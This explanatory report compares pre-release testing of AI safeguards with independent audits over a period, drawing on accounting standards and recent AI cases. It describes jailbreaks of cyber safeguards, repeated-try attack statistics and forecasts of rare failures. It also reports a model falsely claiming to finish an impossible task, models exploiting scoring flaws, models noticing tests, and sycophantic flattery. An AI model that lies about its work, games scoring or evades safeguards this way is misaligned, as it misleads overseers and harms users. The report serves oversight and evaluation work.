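# Auditing deployed AI safeguards over time, compared with testing before release

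## Testing before release and auditing over a period

AI developers protect their services with safeguards, which are technical or human measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks those that seek help with dangerous biology, such as making a virus spread more easily. A reviewer can ask whether the classifier worked when the developer tested it in March, before launch, and whether it worked from April to September, while the public was using the service.

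Answering the March question requires a pre-release evaluation, which is a test of a model or system that someone runs once, before launch. The April-to-September question requires a period audit, in which an independent auditor examines whether controls (the specific activities that make up a safeguard) worked throughout a stated period.

The two answers can easily differ. Suppose that in March a test team sends the classifier 1,000 forbidden requests and it blocks 970. In June an engineer loosens the blocking threshold because biology students have complained about refusals. In July the company opens a new access route for business customers and forgets to connect the classifier to it. The March figure is still correct for March, but someone reading it in October can't tell from it that one group of customers has had no classifier for three months. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that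 the classifier ran on every request from April to September has not yet shown that it recognises dangerous requests, because that requires testing it.

### The terms of a controls audit

An auditor can't check a promise as vague as "We block dangerous biology requests." The auditor needs controls, which are specific, checkable activities through which the company carries out a safeguard, each with an owner and a record. For the biology classifier, one control might be that the serving software passes every request through the classifier before the model answers. Another might be that a named manager approves every change to the blocking threshold, and a third that a reviewer looks within a day at any account with repeated blocks.

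Accountants sort controls by when they act. Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud, while detective controls aim to find and correct those that have already occurred, according to *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which writes auditing standards in the United States. For AI, screening requests is preventive and reviewing accounts is mostly detective.

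The auditor judges controls against criteria, the written requirements for the engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the corresponding international standards. One of them, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), known to auditors as ISAE 3000, uses customer satisfaction to show why criteria matter. One company might measure it by the number of complaints resolved and another by the number of repeat purchases, and they will get different results. Similarly, one criterion for the classifier could be that it screened at least 99.9% of requests, and another that it blocked at least 95% of the forbidden ones. Its performance over the same six months could meet one and fail the other.

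The reporting window is the pair of dates between which the auditor's conclusion applies, here 1 April and 30 September. Within it the auditor asks about two properties of each control:

- Design effectiveness: would the control meet its purpose if people and machines carried it out as described?
- Operating effectiveness: did they in fact carry it out as described, throughout the reporting window?

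In both cases, the AICPA requires that the person who performs a control have the authority and competence to do so. A signature on a threshold change is therefore not enough if the signer had no power to refuse the change.

A safeguard's design and its operation can fail separately. A classifier trained only on English may run without a fault every day and still miss a request in Portuguese because it was poorly designed. A rule that a manager must approve each threshold change may be sensible, but staff may fail to follow it every weekend. An exception is a case in which a control did not work as described, so a skipped approval is an exception. If the company said only that the classifier would screen every request, the missed Portuguese request is a design failure rather than an exception. An English request that the classifier screens and wrongly lets through is harder to categorize,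 because no classifier catches everything. Whether such a miss is an exception depends on exactly what the company said the control would do.

### Where the period audit comes from

The period audit grew out of outsourcing. When a company hands its payroll to an outside firm, the figures in its accounts depend on controls inside that firm, where the company's own auditor does not work. The IAASB staff overview *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2009) describes the usual remedy. The outside firm, or service organisation, writes a description of its controls and asserts that they are well designed and effective. It then engages an auditor to report on that assertion, and its clients' auditors use the report as evidence. A hospital that builds a patient service on a developer's model is in much the same position as the payroll client, since it relies on a classifier it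 cannot inspect.

ISAE 3402, an international standard for these reports, provides for two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description fairly presents the system and whether the controls were suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period.

The full text is available in a national edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), and several of its rules show how much is required for an opinion to hold "throughout" a period. A Type 1 opinion applies to a single date. In a Type 2 report, even the opinions on the description and the design must hold for the whole period, and the description must include relevant changes to the system during that time. The June change to the blocking threshold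 would therefore belong in the company's own description, where a reader could find it. The auditor of a Type 2 report must also describe the tests and their results. Evidence that a control worked in an earlier period does not justify testing it less in the current one.

A Type 1 report and a pre-release evaluation are each tied to a single moment, but they involve different work. The Type 1 auditor assesses whether the controls exist and whether, if operated as described, they would deal with the risks the company has identified. The auditor could form that opinion without sending any forbidden requests, while the pre-release tester sends them but may never ask who is allowed to change the threshold.

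In the United States, the best-known reports of this kind are SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports, whose varieties the AICPA compares in *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). SOC 1 covers controls relevant to clients' financial reporting, and the accounting firm Moore Kingston Smith, in *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained*, treats it as effectively equivalent to ISAE 3402. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports can be Type 1 or Type 2. As in the international model, a SOC 2 Type 2 report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and results.

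The length of the audit period is a matter of choice. The accounting firm Deloitte says that a Type 2 report covers six to twelve months, and that companies mostly commission a Type 1 report only in their first year. But the title page of QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) gives a period of only 92 days, from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. Readers therefore have to check the dates of a Type 2 report to know how long a period it covers.

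Neither framework fits AI safeguards without changes. ISAE 3402 applies only to services likely to matter for clients' financial reporting, and under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, other engagements on controls fall under the general standard, ISAE 3000. SOC 2 is closer, but its five categories were designed for data handling, and a developer could receive a clean SOC 2 report on security while its biology classifier let most dangerous requests through. An auditor of AI safeguards can use the form of a Type 2 report but has to find the criteria elsewhere. The limits on who may read SOC 2 reports are also a problem, because the AICPA restricts them to the service organisation and others who know enough about the system to understand them, while a failed biology classifier might harm many people who have never used the service.

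Some audits of controls give an opinion as of a single date rather than over a period. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 2201* (2007), the auditor of a company's financial controls judges whether a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts, exists on the last day of the financial year. A control that failed in the spring can pass if the company has repaired it by year-end and the auditor has seen enough of the repaired version at work. The parallel AICPA standard also requires evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient time before the date of the opinion, though that time may be shorter than the year. It also allows an engagement to cover a whole period instead. A year-end date makes some sense for financial accounts, because the company can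 still correct an error from May before it publishes them. A company can't take back a dangerous answer its chatbot gave in May, so an opinion as of a single date is a poor model for misuse safeguards.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer assurance rather than certainty. The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance by how far the auditor reduces the risk of giving a clean conclusion when something is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people who rely on the report.

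| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptably low | Higher, but still acceptable in the circumstances |
| Typical work | Tests of controls, evidence from outside the company, larger samples | More questions to staff and analysis of summary figures, fewer items examined |
| Conclusion on the classifier | In all material respects, the controls operated effectively from April to September | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that they did not |

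A limited-assurance conclusion sounds almost as comforting as a reasonable-assurance one, but it is much weaker. An auditor who has checked little will often be able to say that nothing came to their attention, so a limited-assurance report has to summarise the work behind it. The IAASB concedes that the level of assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable. ISAE 3402 does not permit limited-assurance conclusions.

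Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, because the auditor tests only a selection of items, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. "Reasonable" does not correspond to a percentage, and the IAASB states that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified. An auditor can calculate a margin of error for a sample of threshold approvals, but the overall conclusion also depends on judgements about design, the honesty of records and what counts as material, and no formula combines these.

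*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation, and at level 4 can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. An accountant's "reasonable assurance" does not correspond to any of these levels, because it describes the remaining risk that the auditor's conclusion is wrong, while the levels mostly describe how much the auditor could examine and how much they had to take on trust.

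### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Writing about AI often uses evaluation, verification, audit and certification interchangeably, but they mean different things. An evaluation measures how a model or system behaves, for example the share of forbidden requests that a classifier blocks. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement that its classifier covered every access route on 1 July. An audit is an independent examination in which someone gathers evidence, judges it against criteria and signs a written conclusion. In certification, a certifying body formally declares that an organisation or product meets a standard and issues a certificate.

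An audit can include other activities, such as evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties using deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Certification is easier to distinguish from auditing. According to *SOC 2*, from the software-quality reference arc42, a SOC 2 examination produces a report but no certificate, unlike an assessment under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" is using the word loosely, which obscures the report's advantage over a badge: it can list exceptions.

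Accountants also perform agreed-upon procedures engagements. According to the IAASB, the practitioner in such an engagement carries out steps the parties settled beforehand and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. When an outside laboratory runs a fixed set of tests for a developer and publishes the scores, its work is closer to this kind of engagement than to an audit, no matter how independent the laboratory is.

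### Who does the work today

Developers run most pre-release evaluations themselves and invite outsiders to add to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluations of risky capabilities, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which subject-matter experts use the model on realistic tasks. Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have published assessments of this kind, and OpenAI also works with the American and British government institutes for testing AI. OpenAI treats red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, as a separate activity. Much of the other work concerns what a model can do. Outside testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety measures, and only the results with the measures in place give evidence about whether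 a safeguard holds.

Certified public accountants issue SOC reports. According to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the institute sets the professional standards and accounting firms perform the engagements. Other professionals can also use ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants, so a firm of machine-learning specialists could in principle perform an ISAE 3000 engagement.

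No comparable profession exists yet for period audits of AI safeguards. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for building one, report that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Outsiders who get deeper access usually negotiate the terms individually, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. The necessary skills are also split between accounting firms, which know how to test a control over six months, and AI laboratories, which know how to attack a classifier. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor bring in an outside expert for work the auditor cannot do, but the auditor who signs the report remains fully responsible for its conclusion.

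## What a pre-release evaluation can establish

A launch report usually includes several kinds of pre-release evaluation, whose percentages look alike but support different conclusions. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as lie about whether it finished a job. In attacks on safeguards, experts try to get forbidden help from a model while its protections are running.

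### Capability tests

A model that completes a difficult task under fair conditions has the capability, but a low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Today's models use tools to work through long tasks, so their success depends on the surrounding software, called the harness, and on how much computing the testers allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget for its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

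Evaluation results also depend on luck. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published at the model's launch in April, describes an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stop after three attempts will see no success 73% of the time. The single success shows that the model can complete the simulation, though AISI noted that its simulations leave out defensive tools that real networks often have.

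High scores need checking too. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Refusals can hide a capability, so testers often ask for a version of the model that refuses less. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both received one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, ran its tests with the content filters off, but the model itself refused so often in one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

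A capability result tells a reader how much damage a failed safeguard could allow, but not whether the safeguard works.

### Propensity tests

Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Because both models faced the same task, the difference is good evidence that the newer one lies more often in that situation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for concealment. How often it lies to customers depends on how often they give it impossible tasks and on whether it behaves the same way with them as it did with Apollo, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test.

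Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that test results are very difficult to make informative beyond the settings tested. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Testers can make pre-release tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent GPT-5.4 conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. From the results, it estimated that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy before any other protection acted. GPT-5.5 failed almost 18% of the time on a separate set of harassment tests, which OpenAI made deliberately hard by using cases its existing models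 handled badly. Only the lower figure estimates behaviour in use, and it is still imperfect because the conversations come from people who were talking to an older model. OpenAI also calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### Attacks on safeguards

One successful attack proves that the tested configuration has a weakness, though a different classifier or blocking threshold might have stopped the same attack. If no attack succeeds, the evaluation shows only that the testers found no weakness with the time, access and methods they had.

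How much a failed attack shows about a safeguard depends mostly on the effort behind it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, that is, to get past their safeguards with a specially constructed request. A report that testers failed to jailbreak a model is therefore of little use unless it states how many hours they spent. OpenAI recommends that tests of resistance to expert misuse use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. If testers try only simple prompts, their results support claims only about simple prompts. Giving them a far larger budget than any real attacker has could overstate the danger.

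The result also depends on what the testers count as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers sent unchanged requests several times each. Their success rate was 100% when they counted every request that got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. It was 50% when a language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and 42% when the researchers informally read the answers themselves. A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still be useless to an attacker. A scorer can also miss harmful answers, which would make a report of zero failures false.

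### What a run of clean tests proves

If testers send a safeguard 3,000 forbidden requests, score every reply correctly and find no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero. If the requests were an independent random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for requests of that kind is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

Let p be the share of forbidden requests that get past the safeguard. If the testers draw n requests independently and at random, the chance that none of them gets past is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

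(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the limit is about 0.1%.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million similar requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
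| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a million similar requests could still produce about 1,000 failures. There may be none, but 3,000 tests are too few to rule out that many. "Similar" here means other forbidden requests, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

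The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a team writes 30 forbidden requests and rewords each 100 times, it has 3,000 tests. But if all the wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, those tests provide little more information than 30 independent tests, for which the limit is 9.5%.

A failure rate measured before release applies after release only if the test requests resemble the requests people will send. A developer can come close to this for ordinary users by sampling past conversations, but attackers choose requests to get through. Suppose that one wording in 100,000 defeats the safeguard. A random test of 3,000 wordings will miss it 97% of the time. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for randomly drawn requests is about 0.1%. That limit does not cover an attacker who has found the wording. The attacker will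 use it again and can pass it on, so the failure rate among that attacker's requests may then be close to 100%.

### Repeated tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a single refusal does not rule out a harmful reply to the same words. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Testers who send each request once and report a 99% refusal rate have measured the safeguard only against people who try once.

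If a safeguard blocks 99% of forbidden requests on the first try, testers can't tell from that figure alone how it would fare against someone more persistent. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, an attacker who tries each one a hundred times will succeed with 63% of them. If instead one request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, repeated tries don't help the attacker. Both safeguards score 99% on the first try, so to tell them apart, testers have to send each request many times and compare the success rates of different requests.

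Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how often an attacker will succeed given many tries at each request. They try each request a modest number of times, fit a curve to how the chance of success varies across requests, and extrapolate from it. In their model, the share of requests that have failed on every try shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries. The more requests there are that almost never succeed, the smaller α is. Suppose that 40% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 tries and that α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies the 40% by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, so roughly 16% would still have failed every time and the attacker would have succeeded with the other 84%.

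Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict how often attacks would succeed after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that ranking attack methods by their success on the first try can give an order that reverses with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was weaker than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, scoring method and set of requests that produced it, so a developer can't use it to predict the success of a new kind of attack.

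### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The zero-failure bound uses very little of the information a test can provide, since it treats a request the model would always refuse the same as one it would refuse 99 times in 100. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in refusal rate to predict failures that a small test set doesn't contain.

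For each test request, the researchers estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. To predict the score of the request most likely to produce the harmful behaviour among 90,000, they extend the line to a share of one in 90,000 and read off the score there.

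Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error for a developer, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one.

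In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst request would succeed more often than not. More importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the simulated deployment from the same source. They did not study what happens when the two differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

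Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less favourable results when they later applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the prediction was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so these results don't show how large the error would be for a leading model. But the method failed on prompts written by real people, when extrapolating to only about eight times as many.

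Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast based on the ten highest test scores can fail if the worst failures come from a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. The ten scores then all come from more ordinary requests, and no line through them can predict the rare ones. In an artificial example they built, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of requests, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In two constructed settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, though they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

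If a pre-release evaluation forecasts a high rate of safeguard failures, that is a good reason to delay the launch. A low forecast is reassuring only if the developer can show that the test set includes the kinds of request most likely to cause failures, and nobody can list those in advance while attackers are still inventing them.

### The safeguard test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with several safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to the system card, the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier flagged content related to cybersecurity, and a second model assessed the flagged replies and blocked the riskiest. OpenAI could also review and suspend accounts, and vetted security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

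AISI tested these safeguards before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave AISI a new version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented AISI from verifying whether the final configuration was effective.

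The finding is conclusive about the version that AISI attacked. For the public version, OpenAI reported that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate attack campaigns by outside experts. That is useful evidence that the repairs worked against those known attacks, but the safeguard had failed a harder test, in which AISI's experts could invent their own attack. AISI did not get to repeat that test on the repaired version. If its experts had tried for six hours and failed, that would have shown only that the new version could withstand six hours of work by that team, but even that was not known at launch.

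In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued against the release because the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards were good enough. He said a company should not assess its own safeguards when its models pose risks to national security. He acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring added some protection, but objected that nobody independent had established that the safeguards were robust. The system card supports this objection.

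### How long testers get, and with what access

The six-hour jailbreak fitted easily into a short testing period, but attacks on stronger safeguards may not. A safeguard that took forty times as long to break would require 240 hours of work, or six working weeks for one expert. A team with only a few days would probably accurately report that it had found nothing, even though the safeguard could be broken.

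Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for minimum working conditions, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

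Some developers have given outside testers more access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared developers' practices in 2025, relying largely on what the companies reported in a survey. OpenAI reported that its longest period of continuous access before a release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks, and xAI more than five. These are each company's longest periods, so they don't show how long a typical tester had. OpenAI and xAI had also each given at least one outside tester a model without safety training or filters, while Google DeepMind had only switched off the filters.

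Request limits also affect what testers can establish. Google DeepMind and xAI gave testers higher quotas than ordinary customers get, but still capped their requests. A tester under a cap may be unable to send enough requests to lower the zero-failure bound to a useful level, or to repeat each request a hundred times.

Testers may also receive a version that never reaches the public. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the date on the system card. Both differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model.

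### What only a test before launch can do

Despite these limits, a test before launch can prevent harm in ways that no later audit can. An auditor reviewing April to September may not learn until October that a safeguard failed in May. If a tester finds the same failure in March, before launch, the developer can still repair it or cancel the launch.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed Astra's development and launch over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Model Meets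 Its ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Threshold*. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other layers had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

Testing works only if someone with authority acts on the results. Hashim points out that a developer has no obligation to listen to AISI, so in practice a pre-release test stops a launch only when the company decides it should. The company can at least make that decision before the system is released.

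The natural time to examine a model with its safeguards off is also before launch. When a refusal or filter blocks a request on the live service, an auditor can't tell how dangerous the answer would have been. A developer could give an auditor a version without safeguards after launch, but by then the developer has already chosen which safeguards to use. If it learns before launch that the model can carry out a cyberattack on a company unaided, it can decide what protection the launch requires, or whether to restrict access to vetted users.

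Finally, testers can find a hazard before the public encounters it. OpenAI learned of AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 while the people using it were government experts working with requests the company had supplied. OpenAI was able to change the safeguards before the public had access. Without that testing, an attacker might have been the first to find the weakness, and an auditor could have learned of it only from records of the attack, if the service had kept any.

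## Why deployed behaviour departs from what was tested

Users of an AI service interact with a deployed configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), classifiers, thresholds, tools and access routes in force when they send a request. A pre-release evaluation tests one such configuration under the kinds of use its testers thought of. Even if thousands of tests produce no failures, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate applies only to that configuration and those kinds of use. After launch, the configuration can change, people can use the service in ways nobody tested, and attackers can invent new methods. The model may also have behaved differently during the evaluation because it detected that it was being tested.

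### The model is updated

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people had used the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again.

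OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in evaluations on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

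The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test that influenced the decision to launch also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on it.

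A better pre-release test would probably have caught the problem. Testers could have given the model a few hundred messages from people with bad plans and counted how often it encouraged them. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process afterwards. A period audit covering April would only have recorded the failure, since OpenAI noticed it within three days and an auditor would have reported months later. An audit of the previous six months might have been more useful. If its criteria had included the Model Spec, the auditor could have reported a design weakness, because OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test to enforce it. Checking operating effectiveness alone would not have revealed this, because staff ran the tests the process required.

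### The serving system breaks

A service can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fixed on 4 September, with the last platform due by 18 September |
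| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Older, but exposed on 25–26 August | The system sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The misrouting bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' platforms. The rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and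 stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a test through Google would have revealed almost nothing about the problem on Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic's account concerns answer quality and reports no safeguard failure. But a routing fault could also cause requests to bypass a classifier. On a service with a million requests a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would leave 8,000 unscreened daily.

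A fault of that size is easy to miss. If a tester sends 100 separate requests while 0.8% are being misrouted, the chance that none reaches a faulty server is 0.992^100, or about 45%. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If the tester sent all 100 messages in one conversation, the chance of missing the fault would be close to 99%. Even a reply from a faulty server might look normal. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

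No test before Sonnet 4's launch could have found the misrouting or the corrupted output, because Anthropic introduced both bugs in August. Tests before each change to the serving system might have caught them, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The compiler fault was older but would have been harder to catch, because it appeared only under certain conditions and could come and go depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

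A period audit, too, would mostly have recorded these failures after the fact. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. An auditor comparing the change log with the complaints could have made the connection, but probably not until autumn. Repeated tests on the live service during August would have had a better chance of catching the fault while it was still affecting users, and outside checks on which model a service is running might have too, provided they reached the affected servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also says that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, and an outside auditor should expect similar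 limits.

### People use the service in ways the tests did not cover

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had let through some content because they rated its severity too low. The statement came as a California couple blamed ChatGPT for assisting in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

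OpenAI did not say how often its safeguards had weakened in this way. The Decoder reported that the company later put an updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures can't come from the same test of the same model. OpenAI had designed the later tests around challenging cases and did not publish the rates before and after the changes, so the results show that the safeguard improved on those tests but not how often it still fails.

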